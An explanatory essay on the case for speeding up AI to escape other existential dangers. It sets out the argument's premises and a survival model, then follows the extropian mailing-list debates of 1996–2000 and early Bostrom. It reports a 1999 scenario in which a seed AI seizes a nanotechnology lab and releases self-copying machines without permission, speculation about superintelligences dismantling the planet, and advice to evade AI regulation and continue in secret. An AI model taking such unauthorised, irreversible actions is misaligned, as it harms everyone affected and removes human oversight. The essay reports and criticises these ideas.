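# The case for speeding up AI to escape other dangers, from the 1990s to 2026

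## The argument, its premises and the arithmetic of waiting

Since the 1990s some programmers, philosophers and technology writers have argued that humanity would be safer if advanced artificial intelligence came sooner. Many of them accept that AI is dangerous, but they argue that nuclear war, engineered disease or tiny machines that copy themselves could ruin civilisation before it arrives, and that a sufficiently capable AI could guard against all of these. On this view, each year of delay leaves humanity exposed to these dangers for another year, so the sensible course is to build the AI and face its risks once.

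In *History of AI Risk Thought*, a page on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), pedrochaves credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with an early form of the argument that AI might threaten humanity's existence, but that society should probably face that threat in order to solve others. Versions of the argument later appeared among the extropians, a circle of technological optimists who debated on a mailing list in the 1990s, and in effective accelerationism, a movement begun online in 2022 that favours unrestricted technological progress.

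"Advanced AI" in this argument usually means superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The dangers are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002). Because the harm must be permanent, he did not count a world war fought with conventional weapons, which would be horrible but from which humanity could eventually recover.

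Background risk is danger that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. Asteroids are the standard example, also used in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *State vs. step risk*. Without any defence, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. Transition risk is danger incurred once, in passing to a new situation, such as a world with superintelligence. Bostrom later coined the names "state risk" and "step risk" for the two. Background risk always gives some reason to hurry, but whether transition risk favours hurrying or waiting depends on whether extra time makes the transition safer.

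### Five premises and a conclusion

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Danger premise: without advanced AI, other threats carry a substantial chance of catastrophe each year.
2. Rescue premise: advanced AI would remove or greatly reduce those threats.
3. Arrival premise: waiting would not make the arrival of advanced AI much safer.
4. Order premise: those who accept the argument can bring AI forward relative to the other threats.
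5. Value premise: the thing to protect is humanity's long-term survival.

Conclusion: those who accept the argument should speed up AI.

The danger premise is false if the other threats are very unlikely, or if they are terrible but survivable. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the results of a 2022 tournament in which 169 people estimated the chance of various disasters, though nobody can yet check these forecasts. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on short-range questions) gave nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100, disease 0.012%, and natural hazards such as asteroids less than 0.005%. Together these come to about 0.001% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates are far higher. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, combines Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen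 man-made dangers, leaving out AI, and gets about 8% for the century, or a little under 0.1% a year. The two annual figures differ by a factor of more than fifty, partly because Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential, while the tournament figures cover only near-total extinction. This gap could explain a good deal of the disagreement over speed.

The rescue premise could fail if advanced AI helps attackers as much as defenders, or if it brings lasting dangers of its own. McAleese avoids the problem by defining an aligned superintelligence, one whose goals fit human interests, as posing no threat itself and being powerful enough to eliminate the other threats. This definition is legitimate, but it means that any friendly AI that fails to stop a war counts as an arrival that went wrong, so the risk assigned to AI's arrival has to be higher.

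Whether the arrival premise holds depends on what people would do with the extra time. It is false if safety research, testing and institutions improve steadily. It is more plausible if researchers can learn little until they have the real systems to study, or if cheap computing power accumulates during a delay until many careless groups can build what only a few could build before.

The order premise fails if the people persuaded by the argument are too few to change when AI arrives, or if they can change it only by speeding up everything else too. Faster computers and better scientific software help the designer of a pathogen as well as the designer of an AI. A better order also may not require haste, since it could come from Bostrom's differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

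Unlike the other premises, the value premise could not be refuted by any forecast, though a person can reject it. Its usual formulation is Maxipok, a rule of thumb from Bostrom's 2002 paper that one should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive, or about prosperity, has no reason to adopt that rule but may want fast AI on other grounds.

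### Three other arguments for speed

This argument is often confused with other grounds for speeding up AI, such as wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, weighs the growth in consumption that AI might bring against the chance that AI ends humanity. It concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, even on conservative assumptions, and does not call for faster development.

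Another danger is disease. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats ordinary death as the threat to be escaped, pointing out that 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. The paper replaces the argument's value premise with the person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms only to people who exist or will exist anyway. It leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.

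The last is rivalry. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, warns that an authoritarian state might get superintelligence first and use it for conquest. The danger in that case is AI itself, under the rival's control. The aim is to stay ahead, so slowing the rival down would work as well as speeding up at home. If both sides speed up equally, the lead doesn't change, but AI still arrives sooner, as the argument from other dangers recommends.

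The case for AI as a rescuer differs from the cases based on wealth, disease and rivalry because it depends on other threats to civilisation. If nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and every other non-AI threat vanished, only the other three cases would still stand.

### The simplest model

Suppose superintelligence arrives after T years. Until then humanity faces a constant background risk of λ (lambda) a year, so the chance of lasting T years without a catastrophe is exp(-λT). At 0.2% a year, for example, the chance of lasting fifty years is about 90%. On arrival there is a one-off transition risk, a(T), which depends on the date because people may use the time to make AI safer. If the arrival goes well, assume that all danger ends. The chance of coming through is then

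S(T) = exp(-λT) × (1 - a(T)).

The danger premise concerns the size of λ, and the arrival premise concerns how fast a(T) falls. The rescue premise is that no further factor needs to be multiplied in after the arrival. The order premise is that somebody can reduce T without raising λ, and the value premise is that S is the quantity to maximise.

To find out whether a short delay helps, differentiate with respect to T:

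S'(T) = exp(-λT) × [-a'(T) - λ(1 - a(T))].

The exponential is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. Sooner is better when the bracket is negative, which means when

λ > -a'(T) / (1 - a(T)).

On the left is the share of humanity's prospects lost to background danger in a year of waiting. On the right is the yearly proportional gain in the chance that the arrival goes well. (The minus sign is there because a'(T) is itself negative when waiting makes AI safer.)

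Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2% a year and the transition risk is 20%, falling by one percentage point a year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a good arrival from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of about 1.25%, but adds a 0.2% risk from other dangers. The overall chance of coming through rises from 80% to about 80.8%. On these numbers humanity should wait, even though λ is more than twice what Ord's figures imply. The table changes one number at a time.

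| Change to the example | Yearly gain from waiting | Yearly cost of waiting | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 0.2% | Later |
| Background risk is 2% a year | 1.25% | 2% | Sooner |
| Transition risk falls by only 0.1 points a year | 0.125% | 0.2% | Sooner |
| Transition risk is now 2% | 1.02% | 0.2% | Later |
| Transition risk is now 60% | 2.5% | 0.2% | Later |

The result reverses if background risk exceeds 1.25% a year, or if safety work reduces transition risk by less than 0.16 percentage points a year. The present level of transition risk does not change the result, so long as that risk keeps falling by a point a year. This is easy to miss because public argument about AI is so often about the level. An optimist who puts the danger at 2% and a pessimist who puts it at 60% should both wait if waiting lowers the risk at that rate. If waiting does not lower the risk at all, haste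 is better under the formula at any transition risk below 100%, because a constant background risk will eventually destroy humanity.

McAleese puts the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50%, falling by about one percentage point for each year of alignment research, against a background risk of 0.003% a year from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage. McAleese compares the one point directly with the yearly background risk, and so puts the break-even at about 1% a year. By the formula above it is 2%, since half of the futures that a background catastrophe would destroy would have been lost to AI anyway. The estimated background risk is far below both figures, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion that waiting is safer.

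A change of values can also reverse the result, even when the facts about AI stay the same. Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes that people now alive have forty years left on average, which is a death rate of about 2.5% a year. Someone who cares only about living to see the arrival might use that rate in place of λ, and the invented example would then favor speed.

If the transition risk fell by one point a year, it would reach zero after twenty years, which is hard to believe. Suppose instead that safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, so that the risk falls at the same pace at first and then more slowly. The best wait is then about 33 years, by which time the transition risk has dropped to about 3.8%. The chance of survival is about 90%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch. If background risk were 1% a year, the best wait would be under four years. Waiting forever is seldom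 the best choice in this model, but the best launch date is very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well.

### What the model leaves out

Holding λ constant is probably the least realistic part, because AI may raise background risk before it lowers it. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In a related scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, and safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA brought it back to 0.4%.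 An epidemic of that size is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, but the fivefold rise in the first scenario suggests that λ might rise too. Bostrom treats this possibility as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist, though it is equally a reason to pause earlier, before they exist.

Many of the feared threats are also transitions. Self-replicating machines, for example, pose no danger until somebody can build them. McAleese finds the best case for acceleration here, because if superintelligence comes first, humanity faces only one dangerous transition without its help, rather than several followed by AI. An average yearly risk obscures this, since waiting may add almost no risk for a decade and then a great deal.

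Economists have studied a broader version of the problem, in which danger depends on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, observe that faster progress then means less time spent at each dangerous level. If the yearly risk depends only on that level, doubling the speed halves the total risk. Richer societies will also give up more for safety. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that halting progress is not safe once any risky technology exists. However, these results concern technological progress in general, and they help least where the danger comes from making an advance, because going faster does not reduce the number of dangerous advances.

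The simple model has no risk after the transition. Suppose instead that a successful superintelligence leaves a yearly risk of μ (mu). Over any fixed long period, the condition for speed becomes λ - μ > -a'(T) / (1 - a(T)), so only the reduction in risk counts in favour of hurrying. Take a background risk of 2% a year, which is high enough to favour speed in the table. If AI only halves it, the reduction is 1%, less than the 1.25% gained by waiting, so waiting is better. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues more generally that believing existential risk is high tends to weaken the case for reducing it, unless the high risk is confined to a short "time of perils". Anyone who hopes to be rescued by AI has to believe that such a period exists and that AI will end it.

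Finally, no single actor chooses T. Bostrom allows that technical difficulty and competition largely determine when the necessary capability arrives, and that a deliberate pause just before deployment may be easier to control. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value. The formula treats the date and the care taken as separate, but in a race they compete for the same budget, so a firm that moves money from safety to speed brings T forward and also makes a(T) worse.

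The eight cases below run from the extropian mailing list to Bostrom's 2026 paper. Each account covers the danger people hoped to escape, the premises they kept, changed or dropped, how the argument reached them, and how people concerned with AI safety replied.

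## The extropians and the race against nanotechnology, 1996–2000

The extropian mailing list began in 1991. Its subscribers, many of them programmers, expected technology to remove most of the limits on human life, including death, and they argued about how and when this would happen. Muehlhauser (2012) writes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that the list was where many ideas first came up that Bostrom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the programmer and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public. Yudkowsky, who was nineteen at the start of 1999, did the most to turn the case for speeding up AI into a plan with dates.

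### Good, Drexler and Vinge

The idea that survival might depend on an intelligent machine was already more than thirty years old. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

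In the opening sentence, Good says that humanity needs the machine to rescue it and must build it soon, but he doesn't name the danger. Barrat suggests in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good had the nuclear arms race, war and pollution in mind, which is plausible but partly a guess based on Good's life. Good also said the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote the paper often leave out.

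Good later changed his mind. According to Barrat, Good wrote a biographical note in 1998, when he received an award from a computing society, saying he suspected that "survival" in his earlier claim should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and it probably stayed among his papers until Barrat asked for them, so the extropians took up his earlier claim without knowing that he had changed his mind.

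The engineer Eric Drexler described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. In his example, a machine that copies itself every thousand seconds has more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People came to call this outcome "grey goo".

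In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He asked whether anyone could prevent this and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive. The extropians took up the word "Singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change expected to follow, though they did not all accept Vinge's timing. In a 1998 message, the programmer Hal Finney quoted the economist Robin Hanson as saying that both Hanson and the philosopher Max More disputed the timing (Finney (1998)).

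Moravec had already argued in 1988, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other accident would strike sooner or later, and that only a culture growing fast enough could hope to outlast such events. Most of those dangers, however, are not expected by any particular date. If a large asteroid arrives once in many millions of years, building AI ten years earlier barely reduces the risk from one. Nanotechnology made the argument urgent because its believers expected it within a decade or two.

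### The plan

Yudkowsky's web essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) was mainly about how fast events would move once machines did the research. Suppose each doubling of computer speed takes two years of work, done by AIs running on those computers. After the first two years, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Mathematically, an infinite number of doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the series at some point, but even ten doublings would make the machines about a thousand times faster.

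By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to hurry AI mainly because he feared nanotechnology. In *Major Technologies*, a message to the list, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's main hope lay in "a quick kill via AI". He thought the most probable ends for humanity were grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. He expected it all to be over, one way or another, by 2025, or by 2040 at the latest.

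Yudkowsky made the full argument in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), a web document the length of a short book. It set a target of finishing an AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These dates were deadlines rather than forecasts. Yudkowsky thought an AI would have to exist by then to arrive before "other, more destructive technologies".

He defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future. Failure was any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, while a war that killed billions would "probably" count as a partial failure. These definitions contain the value premise in almost pure form, and they include the rescue premise as part of what success means. If a Singularity by definition includes a mind that can prevent catastrophe, reaching it removes the danger, but it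 is still an open question whether the AI that people actually build would be such a mind.

Yudkowsky planned to build a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Each redesign would make it a little better at the next one, until it passed human ability. He thought the nearest existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had found useful ideas in games and circuit design. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to need a vast amount of original programming, more than any single project could afford, whereas most AI researchers had looked for a few simple principles.

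Yudkowsky therefore proposed that volunteers develop a basic AI as open-source software, with code that anyone could read and improve, as other volunteers had done with the operating system Linux. The early versions would help programmers find mistakes and write programs more cheaply. Companies would adopt the software to save money, then pay for improvements, and the growing industry would supply most of what a seed AI needed. Because the AI would start by working on programs, commercial progress would also lead toward an AI that could work on its own code. Finally, a nonprofit institute would rent a supercomputer and run what he called the Last Program.

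To decide which technologies could still matter, he estimated when each would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others helped. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. To catch up with nanotechnology, AI had to gain ten years and uploading thirty. He thought AI could do it because money and programmers could speed up software relatively easily.

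That ruled out a route to superintelligence that some extropians preferred, in which the first superhuman mind would be an uploaded person. In an October 1999 post, Yudkowsky argued that scanning and copying a brain would take extremely advanced nanotechnology and a detailed science of the mind, so anyone able to do it would have been able to destroy the planet or build an AI years earlier. So even someone who trusted an uploaded human more than a designed AI could not expect the upload in time.

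### Why war was worse than an accident

Yudkowsky thought the deliberate use of nanotechnology was far more likely, and would be far more deadly, than the accident people commonly feared, in which a few machines escaped from a laboratory. In January 1999 the programmer Billy Brown objected on the list that the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, had thought hard about preventing grey goo. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Major Technologies* (1999) that "active shields", defensive machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, might cope with a malfunction but would lose to anything built as a weapon.

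He then argued that nanotechnology would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, that a country could develop it with less warning to others, that a surprise attack would be more likely to succeed, and that the winner would gain more. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side expecting to be destroyed if it attacks. An attacker that could disarm its victim at once would no longer expect this. A country that feared being disarmed would therefore have a reason to strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, before its rival's programme was ready.

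This argument is about incentives and does not depend on anybody being careless or mad, but it lacks detail. In the plan, Yudkowsky admitted that he found the "specific descent into chaos" hard to picture, because no one had set out what nanotechnology could do at each stage or how long the stages would last. Without that information, no one can say whether attackers would have the advantage, or for how long.

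Brown also argued that a nuclear war would not end civilisation. He said it might set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, but the survivors would still reach a Singularity. Yudkowsky found this reassuring but doubted that the second attempt would go any better, because the means to make nanotechnology would probably recover before the Internet did. He also asked everyone on the list, whatever their opinion of the Singularity, not to start a nuclear war deliberately.

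In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky also proposed strict security at Zyvex, a company that was trying to build molecular machines. Researchers would work in threes and take the best available lie-detector tests, and ideally the equipment would be kept on the Moon beside a nuclear weapon, though he thought a Moon site was unlikely. Such precautions would have lowered the danger without speeding up AI, but he gave them only a few lines, compared with a book-length plan for AI.

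### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky gave several fallbacks in case the race was lost. People could design "survival stations" in advance, so that as soon as nanotechnology existed, somebody could launch self-sufficient settlements into space before the weapons were ready. The planners would have to put the survival of the species ahead of the survival of individuals, including themselves. He reasoned that as long as some intelligent life remained, somebody would eventually write an AI.

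He had more faith in a "brute-force" seed AI. Programmers would design it for computers that did not yet exist and run it once nanotechnology could build them. Huge computing power would make up for a clumsy design, as it had when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. He called this the most effective strategy if nanotechnology came first. A year earlier, in *Major Technologies*, he had been more pessimistic, expecting such programs to need months of adjustment, during which someone would destroy the Earth.

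Failing that, surgeons might attach tiny devices to neurons to create a person clever enough to finish the job. But machines that can work safely inside a brain are harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. If the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war instead, the remaining task would be to preserve what people knew about AI. He suggested storing records in Australia and making a time capsule that could last a thousand years without civilisation.

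### A 30% chance

In March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it", and probably less. He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass human intelligence was 2020, but expected war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. On his most optimistic estimate, his own AI design, Elisson, would succeed in 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003. A subscriber quoted these estimates in order to disagree with them in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999).

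Nanotechnology arrives first whether one compares the two realistic dates or the two early ones. AI arrives first only if the AI project goes unusually well while the weapons take the expected time. Yudkowsky saw this as the reason to work on AI at once, and as a reason for "not being picky" about the kind of Singularity that resulted.

The formula from the first section converts the figures into a yearly rate. If all the danger falls in the sixteen years from 1999 to 2015, at a constant rate λ, then exp(-16λ) = 0.3 and λ is about 7.5% a year. This is about ninety times the rate implied by Toby Ord's estimates for engineered disease and other non-AI technologies.

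The 7.5% a year is also an upper estimate of the danger from other technologies, since the 30% accounts for every way of failing, including an AI that kills everyone. That same week, in a passage quoted in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Brown, 1999), Yudkowsky called how superhuman AIs would treat people "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Suppose the 30% is the chance of reaching a Singularity multiplied by that coin flip. The chance of reaching it is then 60%, and the rate over sixteen years falls to about 3.2% a year. Yudkowsky did not split the figure this way, and "probably less" would raise the rate again, but the calculation gives an idea of how much the 7.5% may overstate the danger.

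Even the lower rate makes a strong case for haste. If the transition to AI carries a 50% risk, then at 3.2% a year waiting makes sense only if safety work lowers that risk by at least 1.6 percentage points each year. At 7.5%, it would have to lower it by 3.75 points. Two decades later, when people were working full time on the problem, McAleese guessed one point a year. The argument for haste was therefore sound if the danger was anywhere near as great as he believed.

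### The exchange with Li

In October 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H: The next 100 months*, described how he hoped the Singularity would happen. On 8 January 2008 the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, would run a seed AI on spare computing power donated from around the world. By nine in the morning, New York time, the AI would be rewriting itself. By ten it would have taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, and by eleven its self-copying machines would be spreading unseen through the atmosphere. The Singularity would follow at two in the afternoon. The plan called for an AI to release replicators into the air without anyone's permission, which is very close to the disaster it was meant to prevent, so the outcome depended entirely on the AI's goals.

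Three days later a subscriber, Xiaoguang Li (1999), set out the reasoning in *Re: >H: The next 100 months* in order to question it. As Li understood it, destruction is easier than construction, so given humanity's record a nanotechnological war was virtually certain. Waiting for superhuman minds that began as human ones would not help. If they kept their human emotions they would be inconsistent and untrustworthy, and if they lost them their human origin would no longer matter. So the best course was to design a "Power", the list's word for an intelligence far beyond the human, before the war came. No one could predict the result, but at least the odds would no longer be against humanity.

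Yudkowsky agreed with the summary ("So far, so good"). Li did not see why a Power would improve the odds. Given the difference between creator and creation, Li thought it more than 99% likely that people would matter no more to a Power than virus particles do to people. A young Power would probably prevent a war on its own planet to protect itself. After that, Li saw three possibilities.

The Power might help humanity, which Li thought barely possible. It might act against humanity, perhaps by taking the planet apart for material. Or it might leave, and people could then continue toward the war they had just avoided. Building a Power quickly would not help in any of the likely cases. But Li had no better proposal and concluded that the future looked grim.

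Li's third possibility is a good objection to the rescue premise because it does not require a hostile AI. If an indifferent AI goes away, the background risk is unchanged. An AI can reduce that risk permanently only if it is able to protect people, wants to, and stays.

Yudkowsky (1999) replied in the same thread, "I certainly wouldn't put the probability at lower than 10%, or higher than 60%", and added that he could be missing something either way. It is unclear which probability he meant, because Li had just estimated both the odds of humanity surviving a Singularity ("significantly lower than a coin flip") and the chance that humanity would be insignificant to a Power (over 99%). If Yudkowsky's range is for survival, the transition risk is between 40% and 90%. If it is for insignificance, and insignificance means death, the risk is between 10% and 60%. The coin-flip estimate from March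 fits both readings. On either reading, Yudkowsky was far more hopeful than Li, but he was still recommending a project that he thought had at least a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity.

He then listed what he felt fairly sure of. Profit, idealism and the general advance of technology were pushing toward nanotechnology and AI, and both would keep getting easier until one person could build them. "We can't slow down", he wrote, so people could only steer toward one or the other. Some generation had to be the last before the change, so his own had no excuse for leaving the matter to later ones.

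Another item on the list matters more for the argument. He wrote that if benevolent Powers were possible at all, it would be because nothing stood in the way of creating them, not because people had overcome resistance through heroic effort. This is an extreme form of the arrival premise. It treats the danger from AI, however large, as a fact about the nature of minds that extra years of work would barely change. In the notation of the first section, a(T) is flat, so hurrying is the better choice at any transition risk short of certainty. This assumption was enough to produce the conclusion, though the frightening dates made the argument urgent.

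### Mars, error and a society of minds

Another subscriber, den Otter, thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers in the wrong order. He called nanotechnology and ordinary war "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", but said a Power would be like a god. He proposed leaving for Mars when trouble started, living there for at least ten years, and continuing to work on uploading. He thought a rational person would delay the Singularity, almost whatever the consequences, until they could become a Power themselves, since any other Power would have them at its mercy. This rejects the value premise, because den Otter wanted to protect one person's survival and freedom.

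Yudkowsky replied the same day that the chance of a working Mars colony was effectively zero, though a year later his own plan included survival stations in space. Brown explained that a colony would be difficult because an industrial society needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and perhaps several million people to keep inventing things. Of the two dangers, Yudkowsky preferred a Power to "ravenous goo" because only a Power might turn out to be kind. He argued that if everyone tried to be the first Power, they would sabotage one another and each would have a tiny chance of success. He concluded that, almost regardless of how likely AI was to be hostile, people had a better chance of getting what they wanted if they built it as fast as possible.

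"Almost regardless" holds only if the alternative is nearly hopeless. Let p be the chance that an AI built in haste treats people well, and q the chance of a good future without haste. Haste is better when p is greater than q. If q is 2%, a p of 10% is enough to justify haste, but if q is 90%, haste is the worse choice even when the AI is probably safe. Nearly all the disagreement on the list was about q.

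Brown thought q was high, giving humanity a very good chance of surviving the new technologies without an early seed AI, because superhuman minds would then emerge gradually, as a society in which no single mind was invincible. He still wanted speed, partly because he saw little danger in the Singularity and partly because people would go on dying until it came. Dan Clemmensen (1999), in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians*, also mentioned those deaths, and added the risks of war, plague, comets and gamma-ray bursts to the race. He thought the Singularity was inevitable but that people could influence its date. This version of the argument would survive the collapse of the nanotechnology case, though with much less urgency, because dangers such as comets had no 2015 deadline.

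Lyle Burkhead, who saw the discussion as an outsider might, compared the participants to Scientologists. Yudkowsky replied that no "mysterious protective field" guards humanity from its own mistakes. If there is obviously a 1% chance that the Earth will be destroyed, he asked, why not 10%, or 70%, or 95%? This is a fair answer to someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible, but it gives no reason to choose 70% over 1%, and the case for racing depended on which was closer to the truth.

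The most far-sighted objection came in March 2000, in a message in the thread *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. Its author wrote that the greatest risk was probably at the very beginning, when bad programming, bad hardware or some freak mishap could damage an AI's mind and make it unpredictable and dangerous. If that is right, the transition risk depends on how carefully people build the AI, so taking time to be careful can reduce it, which contradicts the assumption that a(T) is flat. But Yudkowsky was willing to accept a very high risk. In January, den Otter had proposed assuming a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and Yudkowsky had answered, "That's good enough for me!" He expected the war to kill everyone if there were no Powers.

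### The premises in hindsight

No nanotechnological war took place before 2015, but this is weaker evidence against the danger than it seems. If the danger was 7.5% a year, humanity still had a 30% chance of surviving, and only survivors could observe the outcome. The predicted dates for the technology are a better test. In the plan, Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, then moved the middle of the estimate from 2012 to 2010 or earlier after a series of laboratory advances and investment announcements. By the end of 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose molecular assembler. The danger premise failed because its proponents took early results, such as moving single atoms, as signs that the rest would soon follow.

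Drexler's view of the danger changed too. In a Times Higher Education article, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he maintained that advanced nanotechnologies raise serious concerns. His dismissal of grey goo weakens the case for a laboratory accident more than the case for Yudkowsky's war, which needed only a decisive weapon. The reasoning about surprise attacks and deterrence may be correct for some future technology, but it was wrong about what would exist by 2015.

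AI did pull ahead of nanotechnology, as the extropians had wanted, but mainly because nanotechnology stalled. Their plan contributed little. The open-source industry that was supposed to produce a seed AI never appeared, and the systems that eventually made AI powerful learned from enormous amounts of data instead of growing from hand-written code. If the extropians had brought AI forward by ten years, there would have been no nanotechnological war to escape, and they would have had ten years less to learn how to control the AI.

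The rescue premise is still untested, since no superintelligence has yet been in a position to protect anyone. Yudkowsky came to think he had been too hopeful about it, and in a message of December 2004 he wrote that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. That phrase implies more confidence than the estimates he had given on the list, which were a coin flip and a range of 10% to 60%. Either he had privately been more confident than those estimates, or he later remembered it that way. The idea that a good outcome would come by itself or not at all had discouraged any effort to bring it about, and he gave up that idea during the following years.

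None of this touches the value premise, but someone who holds it could accept every correction above and conclude that AI should come later.

### Programmers, donors and the public

The argument spread on the mailing list because people argued against it. Objections from Li, den Otter and Brown led Yudkowsky to give dates and probabilities he might otherwise have kept to himself, and because the archive later went online, readers could find the exchanges decades afterwards. Yudkowsky planned a series of documents for people outside the list. Magazine articles would mention the Singularity gently and give a web address, essays such as *Staring into the Singularity* would take curious readers further, and technical documents would follow for those still interested. Writers could leave out the stranger parts at first, as long as readers who went on to the whole story would not feel that anyone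 had lied to them.

Yudkowsky guessed that it would take at least a thousand readers to produce one useful singularitarian (someone who works to bring about the Singularity), and perhaps a tenth as many if they already liked advanced technology. His first targets were therefore science-fiction magazines and places where programmers gathered, such as the technology site Slashdot. Programmers could contribute code as well as money, and he believed every true hacker wanted to write an AI and save the world. At least some programmers took up the idea. *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, a 1999 message to the list, imagined a huge open-source AI project giving the computer industry a cause, with Yudkowsky and Clemmensen among its forerunners. Yudkowsky also wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, partly to hold the new community together and partly to give it something short to show others.

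In March 1999 Yudkowsky also asked the wealthier people on the list what they would fund, saying that the cause had less money than time and brains. The plan estimated that starting would cost about $100,000, and that $300,000 would be needed to be sure of lasting three years. Most of the later money was to come from Silicon Valley millionaires.

Yudkowsky wanted the general public to hear as little as possible and hoped to reach the Singularity without its ever becoming a political issue. He wanted supporters to resist any attempt to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if resistance failed. He thought the open-source project should be ready to move to Australia or China and, if necessary, to continue in secret. If delay means extinction, a regulator who causes delay threatens humanity, even with good intentions. The same reasoning gave people outside the movement very little opportunity to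 check whether the danger was real.

The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000 to build a seed AI, a technology its founders later came to fear. By the following April, Yudkowsky had marked most of the plan obsolete. He now thought a small private team could write the AI without open-source volunteers or a new industry.

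## Bostrom's case for superintelligence before nanotechnology, 2002–2003

In April 2001, after Yudkowsky had given up most of his plan, Nick Bostrom spoke at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute in Palo Alto about the ways humanity might end. In May Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale, posted the written version to the extropian list. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, he suggested the text might grow into a white paper. He published it in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2002 as *Existential Risks*. Two shorter papers followed in 2003, one on the ethics of building superintelligence and one on what is lost by delaying technology.

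Bostrom had been arguing with Yudkowsky on the list for years. In December 1998 Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom (1998) answered that people should climb aboard before it picked up speed and "try to get into the driver's seat". He meant they should define a moral system that put great value on human survival, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it.

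Yudkowsky objected that a rigid definition of "human" could trap people forever in lives they were forbidden to change. Bostrom proposed a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision. He admitted that if people got the values wrong, they might be finished. The following March, Billy Brown wrote that a Power would hardly care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if the Power were even slightly better off with the atoms, everyone could die, unless people had been wise enough to make it ethical.

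Bostrom never accepted Yudkowsky's assumption that more work would barely change the danger from AI. If the outcome depends on the values the builders put in, careful builders are more likely to get a good outcome, and the time they have to prepare matters.

### The dangers in order

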